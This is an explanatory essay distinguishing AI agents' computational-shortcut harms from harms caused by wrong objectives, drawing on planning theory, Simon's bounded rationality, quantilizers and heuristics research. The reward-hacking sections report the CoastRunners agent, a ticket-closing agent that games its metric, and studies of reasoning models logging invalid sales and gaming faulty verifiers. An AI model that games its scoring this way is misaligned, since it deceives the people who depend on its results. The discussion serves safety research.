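# Harms from an AI agent's computational shortcuts, as distinct from harms from wrong goals

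## Bad goals, missing information and computational shortcuts

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to achieve an objective, such as a robot steering along a pavement or a program that edits files and sends email on someone's behalf. An agent can do harm because its designers rewarded the wrong thing or left out something that people cared about, and this is what people usually suspect. It can also do harm when it has the right objective and all the facts it needs, because it did not work out what those facts implied. Working everything out takes time, memory and processing power. Practical agents therefore take computational shortcuts, steps that use less of these by giving up part of the full calculation. Many of these shortcuts are harmless, but some cause damage.

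Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, describe a robot travelling along a pavement beside a street. It may slide into the road at any speed, but a slide is more likely when it goes fast. Suppose its designers gave it a sensible cost function, which penalises a few lost seconds lightly and a trip into traffic very heavily, and its stored data include the correct odds of a slide. If the robot saves computing time by considering only the most likely result of each movement, it ignores the possibility of a slide, because even at high speed the most likely result is that nothing goes wrong. Going fast and going slowly then differ only in how long the trip takes, so the robot goes fast. For the same reason, it would choose a short route along the kerb over a longer one set back from the road.

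Nobody gave this robot a bad goal, and nobody kept the risk from it either.

### Where the harm gets in

The robot's objective is what its designers set it to achieve. Here they wrote it as a cost to minimise, but in other systems it is a reward to maximise or an instruction in plain language. The robot's information is what it has stored or can sense about the world, including the odds of a slide. The planner is the procedure that turns the objective and information into an action, such as moving forward at high speed.

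Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use a standard formula for what a planner of this sort has to compute. The expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

where *C* is the immediate cost of the action, *T* is the probability that the action leads to a particular next state *s′*, and *V* is the lowest expected cost of finishing the job from that state onwards. The planner works out *Q* for each available action and picks the action with the smallest value. The sum runs over every state that could come next, so for the robot it includes the state of sitting in the road.

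If the designers chose *C* badly, the objective is misspecified, and the agent will do the wrong thing even when it computes *Q* perfectly. If *T* is wrong, perhaps because nobody told the agent that wet paving is slippery and it never had a chance to learn, the agent lacks information. With a computational shortcut, *C* and *T* are still correct, but the planner skips some terms of the sum, stops looking after a few steps, or works with rounded numbers, and so arrives at a *Q* that does not follow from the agent's own data. Given more time, the pavement robot could have found the danger using the goal and information it already had.

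*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions self-driving cars in Boston that stopped in front of seagulls because they were programmed not to run into obstacles and the gulls would not move. The goal of avoiding obstacles was correct. The failure came from missing information, because the cars' programming did not include the fact that edging forward can startle birds away. The developers later added it.

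The same article describes a car that drives through a puddle at speed and soaks the people on the pavement. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to the limited scope of the car's model, but the model leaves out the fact that people mind being splashed, which in the formula is a fault in *C*. The splash would look the same to the pedestrians, but it would be a shortcut case if the car did assign a cost to splashing people and had the puddle and the pedestrians in its sensor data, then skipped the check to save a few milliseconds.

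Research on world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, makes similar distinctions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate hazards that are missing from the reward or cost function from hazards that the function includes but that bad predictions make look smaller than they are. Otherwise, they argue, engineers may blame an inaccurate model when the real problem is that nobody wrote the safety objective. They also distinguish bad predictions caused by training data that never contained a hazard from those caused by an internal state that dropped it during compression. The first cause is missing information, and the second is a computational shortcut, as when a robot sees an obstacle but loses it while compressing a long history of observations into a small internal state.

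Wang and colleagues also warn designers choosing what to compress that a detail irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety. Their evidence for this kind of harm is indirect. The experiments they survey show that irrelevant scenery can degrade the performance of agents that learn from images, but none identifies which features encode a physical hazard in a deployed system.

### Why agents cannot do the whole calculation

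The planner can be made to evaluate everything instead of taking the shortcut, but this works only for small problems. When an agent can always see what state it is in, the time needed to find the best plan grows only as a polynomial in the number of states, a standard result in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the world. If there are *n* yes-or-no variables, such as whether the door is open or the floor is wet, there are 2ⁿ possible states. Twenty variables give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion.

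A better algorithm can't be relied on to get around this. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) studied problems described compactly by variables instead of a list of every state. He proved that deciding whether a successful plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If plans are limited to a polynomial number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and most theorists expect that no fast general algorithm exists for that class either. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that in some domains the only valid plans may need exponential space, so an agent could not store such a plan even if it did not have to find it.

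These are worst-case results. Many practical problems have enough structure to be much easier, and the theorems rule out a general guarantee without showing that any particular robot must take shortcuts. But most robots also have deadlines. A robot on a pavement has only a moment before its next decision is due, and it keeps rolling while it calculates. Memory is also finite, so no agent can keep every detail it has observed. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein acknowledge that a planner could always reduce the harm they study by using the full model, but that doing so would defeat the purpose of simplifying.

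Economists had faced the same difficulty with people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) objected to the "economic man" of standard theory, who has a clear view of his options, ranks every outcome and calculates which choice is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed basing the theory of choice on the information and computing capacity that the chooser actually has. He wrote of "limited" rationality, and the field that grew from this work is called bounded rationality, the study of good decisions by agents with limited time, memory and information.

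Simon used chess to measure how much computation a shortcut can save. In the middle of a game, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about thirty million years. Simon tried a simpler method on two positions. He looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, tested it against the opponent's replies, and dropped it if one of them spoiled the win. He had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position. A player who uses this method settles for a good move instead of searching for the best one. In 1956 Simon called this "satisficing".

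A chess player has complete information from the board and the rules, so any harm from a shortcut in chess is separate from harm caused by missing information. Simon's other main example, selling a house, mixes the two. The seller receives offers one at a time and accepts any offer above a set price, which is $15,000 in the example. To calculate the best price to set, the seller would need almost complete knowledge of how likely each offer is in every later period. Sellers don't have that knowledge, so they start high and adjust as offers come in. If the house sells for too little, part of the loss comes from missing information and part from calculations the seller didn't do. Bounded rationality covers both, so it is a broader idea than the computational shortcut.

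Simon did not claim that the approximations people use are the best available to them. He also saw that simplifying a situation in order to make a choice creates discrepancies between the simplified picture and the real world. He used these discrepancies to explain how organisations behave, and the robot in the road is an example of the same kind of discrepancy.

### What "side effect" came to mean

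*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If the most effective route runs through a vase of water, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking that vase, but the robot might damage many other things in the room, from the walls to the electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list them all. When an objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the agent acts as if the rest doesn't matter, and it may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

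Amodei and colleagues classed side effects under wrong objectives, which lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Under their definition, every side effect results from a bad goal.

Three years later Saisubramanian and Zilberstein applied the term to the pavement robot, whose objective need not have such a gap. They count it as a harm when the robot reaches a state that its simplified plan ignored, has no action ready, and must stop and work out a new plan in a place that a person has marked as unsafe for replanning, such as the street or the middle of an intersection. An agent with the complete model never has to replan, so this harm comes entirely from simplifying the model to save computation.

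They may have stretched the word too far. The box-moving robot could predict that the vase would break and would go ahead anyway, whereas the pavement robot never computed that it might slide into the street. The two problems also need different remedies. A penalty for breaking vases changes what the box-moving robot does, but a penalty for landing in the street has no effect on the pavement robot, because its planner has already excluded that outcome.

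The broader usage still has an advantage, since an observer can call what happened to the vase or the pedestrian a side effect before knowing why it happened. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They accept that misaligned systems are more likely to produce them, but deny that a side effect alone shows misalignment. They list computational complexity among the reasons why agents use models that lack relevant details.

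*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a case that could be classed as either a wrong objective or a shortcut. An office-cleaning robot's real objective might be how a person would judge the office after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Developers don't have time to supply that judgement for every training example, so they use a sign that is easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. If they reward the robot for the absence of visible dirt, it may end up with the wrong objective, even though their motive was to save effort. But if the robot still aims at the thorough judgement and could estimate it, but checks for visible dirt because that is quicker, its mistakes come from a shortcut. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which objective the robot ended up with, which can be hard to establish for a trained system.

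### Reward hacking is a goal problem

People also say that an agent takes a shortcut when it games its score. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on this behaviour, uses the heading "Shortcut" for sentences like one where a model reasons that its metric rewards closed support tickets, so it can close them without fixing anything and let the problems come back as new tickets. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it belongs with misspecified objectives.

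The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* how researchers trained an agent on the in-game score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, timing each loop to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The agent did well at what its objective specified, so the harm did not come from a computational shortcut, and more computing power would at best have made it better at circling.

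An agent scored on how many tickets it closes would still benefit from closing them without fixing the faults, even if it had unlimited time. It may even score higher this way than by making repairs, since every problem that returns is another ticket to close. People presumably call this a "shortcut" because closing a ticket takes less work than fixing the fault behind it.

Some reward hacks exploit a bug in the simulated world while the scoring rule looks reasonable, so they may seem less clearly a result of wrong goals. Dharna and colleagues treat the boundary between such bugs and flawed scoring rules as fuzzy, because the reward and the limits of the environment together specify the task. The designers wanted the agent not to use the bug but failed to express that.

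Making an agent more capable also affects reward hacking and shortcut harms differently. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a fixed, misspecified objective about outcomes brings about catastrophe. They argue that such objectives are always misspecified. Under those conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The pavement robot, by contrast, has a sound objective and becomes safer once its planner has the capacity to consider the slide. An agent can have both faults, in which case more computing power may prevent shortcut harms but worsen reward hacking.

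## How much of a loss is due to the goal and how much to the shortcut

If an agent with a bad objective and a planner that takes shortcuts does damage, its owners will want to know how much of the damage each fault caused. They can correct one fault, measure how much the loss falls, and then correct the other. But the answer can depend on which fault they correct first, and the same shortcut can look harmful in one order and protective in the other.

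### Correcting one fault at a time

Let V(planner, objective) be how good the outcome is for the people affected, judged by what they want even when the agent pursues something else. The planner is "full" if it does the whole calculation and "short" if it takes a shortcut. The objective is "right" if it matches what those people want and "wrong" otherwise. The agent has the same information in every case, so that the effect of a missing fact isn't mistaken for the effect of a shortcut.

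Take these invented values:

| | Right objective | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 100 | 20 |
| Short planner | 80 | 60 |

The agent that did the damage has the short planner and the wrong objective, so people ended up with 60 when they could have had 100. The loss to explain is

$$V(\text{full},\text{right})-V(\text{short},\text{wrong})=100-60=40$$

If the engineers correct the objective first, the value rises from 60 to 80, so the goal accounts for a loss of 20. When they then replace the planner, the value rises from 80 to 100, so the shortcut accounts for the other 20.

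Replacing the planner first lowers the value from 60 to 20, because a full planner pursues the wrong objective more thoroughly. Correcting the objective then raises it to 100. By this calculation, the goal accounts for a loss of 80, and the shortcut was preventing a loss of 40. The total loss is 40 in either order, and both calculations are correct.

Banks have the same problem when a forecast of loan losses changes from one year to the next, because the loans, the economic scenario and the models have usually all changed at once. Analysts swap in the new inputs one at a time and rerun the forecast after each swap. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, show that the effects of the swaps always add up to the total change, but that when inputs interact, their shares depend on the order of the swaps. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise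 Shapley decompositions* (2023) points out that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another.

With two faults, the split comes out the same in both orders only when the shortcut costs the same under either objective:

$$V(\text{full},\text{right})-V(\text{short},\text{right})=V(\text{full},\text{wrong})-V(\text{short},\text{wrong})$$

In the example, the left side is 20 and the right side is −40. The difference of 60 is the interaction between the two faults. If V(full, wrong) had been 80 instead of 20, both sides would equal 20, and each fault would account for a loss of 20 whichever the engineers corrected first. That could happen when the faults affect separate parts of a job, as with a delivery robot whose objective ignores noise at night and whose planner picks slightly long routes by day.

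One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up what a group has produced. Here it gives the goal a loss of 50 and the shortcut a loss of −10, which add up to 40. The −10 makes the shortcut look mildly helpful, but removing it would increase people's loss by 40 under the present objective and reduce it by 20 under the right one. An engineer deciding what to change needs those two figures, and the average doesn't show them. Reporting all four values is easy enough with two faults, but ten faults would mean evaluating 1,024 combinations.

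The order of repairs matters even if nobody cares about apportioning blame. In the example, the engineers should fix the objective first, because the value then rises from 60 to 80 to 100, whereas fixing the shortcut first would drop it to 20. Fixing the objective first isn't always best, though. Suppose the pavement robot's engineers had noticed it sliding into the street and had added a heavy penalty for speed without looking at the planner. The penalty would make the objective wrong, because people don't mind speed as such, but it would keep the robot slow. If someone removed the penalty while the planner still ignored slides, the robot would go back to full speed beside the traffic.

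### Why a weaker planner can do less harm

There are theoretical reasons to expect a low value where the table has 20, though that number may look contrived. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. The agent's objective includes some of these attributes but omits at least one.

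In their example, a website ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and a ranking's value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective.

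If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible ranking sets each of the four to 5, for a total of 20. A system that fully maximises revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. The total may be higher before the system finishes optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine starting from a chronological or random ranking, which already has plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimises, the total first rises, then levels off and falls.

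This happens because the agent can improve its score as long as it can trade a little of an attribute that its objective leaves out for a little more of one that it includes. If the agent ever settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. With a minimum of zero, the website loses about 6 out of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation of an incomplete objective eventually takes people below any given level of value, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses up.

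An objective that includes every attribute people value can still be dangerous if it weights them wrongly. If people value two attributes as 2a + b and the agent maximizes a + 2b, it will favor b at the expense of a. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that if there is a terrible state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective that rewards everything people care about will lead the agent there.

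Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any agent that eventually pushes its score as high as possible. An agent that stops early because it runs out of computing time can leave people better off, but the model doesn't imply that a weak agent is safe. A clumsy agent might destroy a great deal of community well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and if the designers have to allow for this, their safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could guarantee even a small early improvement only by assuming that the agent wastes nothing and that its objective covers the attributes people care about most at that moment.

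*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often stronger optimisation of a wrong objective backfires, using small artificial worlds such as grids and trees. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The researchers gave each world a true reward and a series of substitutes that differed from it by increasing amounts, then varied how hard the agent pursued the substitute. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent pursued the substitute harder. In the rest, full optimisation served the true reward as well as any weaker setting did. The researchers drew the rewards at random, so we can probably learn little from these proportions about objectives that people write with care.

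Their weaker agents calculated the value of every action in full and then chose with some deliberate randomness, so they weren't taking computational shortcuts. A planner that skips part of the calculation makes more systematic errors, which may not fade out as harmlessly as random ones.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation stays useful when extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors in the objective's score. When extreme errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and optimising harder makes outcomes worse.

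Language models allow a more direct comparison, because a developer can change how long a model reasons without changing what it knows. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models tasks with exploitable scoring, including a sales job in which they could meet a quota only by logging invalid sales. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort exploited the scoring more often at the higher level, although the error bars overlapped for three. More reasoning also made every model cheat less on at least one task. Two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with no reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a more consistent trend for one model family, GPT-5-mini, which gamed a faulty checker more at each higher reasoning setting.

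*SpecBench* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It evaluated coding agents on one visible and one hidden set of tests, and the stronger models had a smaller gap between their results on the two. But stronger models usually differ in training and have more knowledge, so this comparison doesn't hold information fixed. The studies of reasoning effort are closer to the comparison required for the table. They suggest that thinking less slightly reduces exploitation of a bad objective on average, though not on every task.

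### Quantilizers

In all these cases, any protection is accidental. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent that deliberately holds back, which she called a quantilizer. She proved a limit on the harm it can do and presented the design in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a formal version of Simon's satisficing.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by its own objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. With q = 0.1 it chooses from the top 10 percent, and with q = 1 it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it comes close to choosing the highest-scoring action that the person might conceivably take.

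Because the agent squeezes all its choices into a fraction q of the base distribution, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the objective leaves out, where c is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(a)]$$

This holds even if nobody knows what c is. If a person would take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in a hundred thousand, while an agent that maximises the same objective might take it every time.

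This isn't automatically a computational shortcut, since ranking every action could take a lot of work. The agent can use less computation by drawing ten suggestions from γ and taking whichever scores best. It can choose an action only if that action is among the ten, so the chance of choosing it is at most ten times its chance under γ, and the expected hidden harm is at most ten times the person's. Drawing only ten suggestions both saves computation and limits harm, because the agent never looks at the strange actions that a full search would turn up.

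The pavement robot's shortcut gives no such protection, because it limits which consequences the robot considers and still lets it pick the best-looking action from all those available. With a wrong objective, the robot would search just as hard for a high score while misjudging the consequences. Shortcuts that limit which actions an agent considers may protect people from a bad objective, but shortcuts like the robot's have no general tendency to do so.

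The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to γ, so if ordinary behaviour already carries a serious risk, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. With q = 0.1, two separate choices can make a particular pair of actions a hundred times as likely as under γ, and ten choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from a combination of actions that are harmless individually.

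*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee also depends on the direction of the error. The guarantee holds when the objective can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only up to a fixed limit. If the large errors can only be underestimates, either plain imitation or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee. If the error can be large in both directions, only imitation offers any guarantee.

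Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them on recordings of people playing. One was a pinball game in which a player can pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the true measure than agents that maximised the faulty reward. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee covers only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation, and the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers.

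Keeping an agent close to familiar behaviour also rules out improvements that nobody has tried. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) analyses a related method that keeps an agent near a base policy, and notes that the method can't find an improvement that requires doing something the base policy never does. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind judged that limiting how strongly an agent optimises would probably not be worthwhile as a safety measure, because it would hold back all of the agent's planning.

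### Choosing the comparison

The 100 in the table is for an agent that nobody can build for most practical problems, so part of the loss attributed to the shortcut was unavoidable. Mei and Lin require every combination of inputs in their bank forecasts to be one that analysts can actually run, and the same condition applies here.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes a more realistic standard than perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would lose tournament games on time, so it wouldn't be the best player even by the standard of winning games.

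They suggest choosing among programs instead of among actions. For a machine M, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where 𝓛<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs that M can run and **E** is the range of situations it will face, weighted by how likely they are. V is now the average value that a program achieves on that machine, with the time it spends thinking taken into account. By definition, no other program for the same machine does better on average.

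An optimal program can still do harm. One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives within ten seconds, with every moment equally likely. An optimal program runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. Half the time, the deadline comes when it has only the answer worth 0.2. One time in five, the deadline comes before it has any answer, and no other program built from these procedures could have avoided this. The average value is 0.25, compared with 0.7 for an imaginary agent that could run the slowest procedure instantly.

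Russell and Subramanian use the same approach for a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. The machine jams if a new letter arrives before it has dealt with the last one. Since letters arrive at irregular intervals, even the best program can send some letters to the wrong bin and sometimes let the machine jam. A pavement robot could also have the best program for its processor and still hit someone. The best program is the one that does best on average, so it might skip a check that matters on one street in ten thousand because the time saved helps on all the others.

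In that case the fault may lie with whoever chose the processor or decided how fast the robot should travel, since a slower robot has more time for each decision. We can account for this by comparing the agent with planners that someone could really have used. Suppose that, with the right objective, the present program scores 80, the best known program for the same hardware scores 86, and a planner with ten times the computing time scores 94. Better programming would have recovered 6 points, and more computing time another 8. Neither would have recovered the last 6 points, up to the ideal of 100.

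Usually no one can identify the best possible program for a machine, so the best known program has to stand in for it. Russell and Subramanian prove that certain programs are bounded-optimal, but only for very simple agents, and they don't attempt to identify the best chess program for an ordinary computer of the time. They also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well in the worst case as any rival on the original machine, once the problems are complex enough. Slow hardware alone can't explain why a program fails this standard.

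If Marklund and colleagues are correct that fixed objectives about outcomes are always misspecified, nobody can run the agent with a perfect one, so the comparison also has to use the best available objective in place of the right one.

Anyone who quotes a figure for the shortcut's share of a loss should say which planner they used for comparison, because that choice can change even the figure's sign. Suppose that under the wrong objective, the value to people is 60 with the current planner, 65 with ten times the computing time and 20 with a thousand times, rising and then falling as in the website example. The shortcut then leaves people 5 worse off than the tenfold planner would, but 40 better off than the thousandfold planner would.

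## When a shortcut suits its environment

Psychologists have found many cases where a shortcut works better than a full calculation, even for an agent with the right objective. The examples so far assumed the opposite. People who have to predict something from limited evidence can get more answers right by ignoring part of that evidence, even when using it would take no extra effort. Other psychologists accept that a shortcut may lower the quality of a decision, but argue that the time it saves can matter more.

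Both groups have good evidence that shortcuts often work. But they mostly measure how often a rule gives the right answer, or how much it earns on average when little is at stake. A rule can do well on these measures and still cause serious harm.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe how a baseball fielder can catch a high ball. He fixes his gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same. This brings him to where the ball lands, even though he ignores its speed, its spin and the wind. They call such a rule a heuristic, an efficient procedure that ignores information. They hold that whether a heuristic is good or bad depends on how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it, and they call this fit ecological rationality.

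Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city, and ranks them by validity:

$$v_i=\frac{\text{number of correct inferences using cue }i}{\text{number of possible inferences using cue }i}$$

Suppose that in 100 pairs of cities where only one has a team in the top soccer league, the city with the team is larger 80 times. The validity of that cue is 0.8. Take-the-best then works as follows:

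1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that is true of one city and false of the other.
3. Infer that the city with the cue is larger.

The rule might check first whether each city is the national capital, then whether it has a top soccer team, then whether it has a university. If neither city is the capital and only one has a team, the rule picks that city without checking for universities.

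Gigerenzer's group expected take-the-best to be a little less accurate because it was so simple. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that adds up all the cues, weighted to best fit the known cases. Across 20 sets of data, on subjects from city sizes to school dropout rates, regression looked up 7.7 cues on average and take-the-best only 2.4. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. When the researchers asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

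In 2003 Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city problem against stronger competing methods, including a neural network. It matched or beat them when the methods had learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, and did worse when they had learned from more. But the test included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that memorise. Brighton repeated the comparison, testing only on new cities, and take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size.

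Gigerenzer and Brighton call these less-is-more effects, meaning that past some point more information or computation makes a method less accurate, even if it takes no effort. They don't mean that the least information is always best.

### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians split a method's prediction error into three parts:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

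Imagine giving the same method many different samples of data from the same world. Its bias is the gap between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is how much its answers change from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove. (AI researchers also use bias and variance to describe how AI systems fail.)

A simple method tends to have more bias because it can't represent every pattern. A flexible method can represent more of them, but it has more variance because it also fits chance patterns in the data. In an invented example with 30 observations, a simple method has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a flexible one has no bias and a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 5 for the simple method and 9 for the flexible one. Ten times as many observations usually cuts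 variance to about a tenth, so with 300 observations the errors would be about 4.1 and 0.9, and the flexible method would be much more accurate.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted those 30 days more closely, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a location where the true temperature curve had degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true one.

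Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring how cues overlap. If capitals usually have top soccer teams, then knowing that neither city is a capital changes how useful a team is as a clue. A more thorough version of the rule recalculates each cue's validity given the cues before it. This version fits known cases better, but it must estimate many more quantities from the same data, and its predictions were worse in the city test.

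The thorough version can also predict better than take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested both in two artificial environments. The thorough version did better where the cues were unrelated to each other, and take-the-best did better where every cue was closely tied to the answer. Neither rule had any meaningful bias in either environment, so the difference came almost entirely from variance. A proof that take-the-best is unbiased in some environment therefore doesn't establish that it will predict well there.

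This defence of shortcuts applies only when the agent must estimate things from limited data. The pavement robot already had the correct odds and penalties, so it had no variance to reduce, and ignoring the slide could save time but not improve the plan.

Some shortcuts do no damage even when the agent has perfect information. Suppose the correct method is to add up cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and take-the-best always gives the same answer as the full sum. The robot's shortcut doesn't meet this condition, because the slide it ignored could change its choice.

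### Splitting money equally

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide money among investments for the best balance of return and risk. But he split his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton use this example to introduce the 1/N rule, which puts the same amount into each of N investments.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 models, including Markowitz's and several designed to reduce errors in its estimates. They used seven datasets and judged each strategy on data that hadn't been used to fit the models. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal splitting on return relative to volatility (the Sharpe ratio), on the guaranteed return an investor would consider equally good (the certainty-equivalent return), or on the amount of trading required. According to Gigerenzer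 and Brighton, the 1/N rule ranked first of the 15 strategies on certainty-equivalent return, second on trading and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

Markowitz's method needs an expected return and a volatility for each investment, plus a measure of how each pair moves together. For 25 investments, that is 350 numbers, all estimated from past prices. The models in the test had ten years of data. Using figures that match the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimising strategies would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split among 25 investments, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. The market would hardly stay the same for that long. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) replicated the study and found that equal splitting is still hard to beat.

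### Heuristics and biases

Many people had come to think of heuristics as a source of mistakes, largely because of experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began publishing in the 1970s. They found that people's judgements break the laws of logic and probability in systematic ways, and attributed this to fast but fallible heuristics. They accepted that heuristics are often useful, but they looked for errors in nearly all their experiments.

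In one study, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but two-thirds of the participants chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by the availability heuristic: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and words are easier to recall by their first letter than by their third.

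Gigerenzer and Brighton object that the five letters were unusual, since most consonants are more common as the first letter of a word, and that nobody had measured how easily the words came to mind. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer measured this with many more letters, neither the speed of recall nor the number of words recalled predicted people's judgements.

More broadly, Tversky and Kahneman judged reasoning by whether it followed logic and probability theory, while Gigerenzer and Brighton judge a rule by whether it succeeds in the environment where people normally use it. Someone who believes that consonants usually come first will be right about most consonants, but will look irrational in an experiment that uses only the exceptions.

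### Making the best use of limited thinking

A group of psychologists and computer scientists has proposed another standard, called resource rationality. Lieder (2020) defines it as reasoning with strategies that "make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources". It builds on Russell and Subramanian's idea of the best program for a given machine, with a brain in place of the machine. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, write the best heuristic for a single decision as

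$$h^\star=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]\Big)$$

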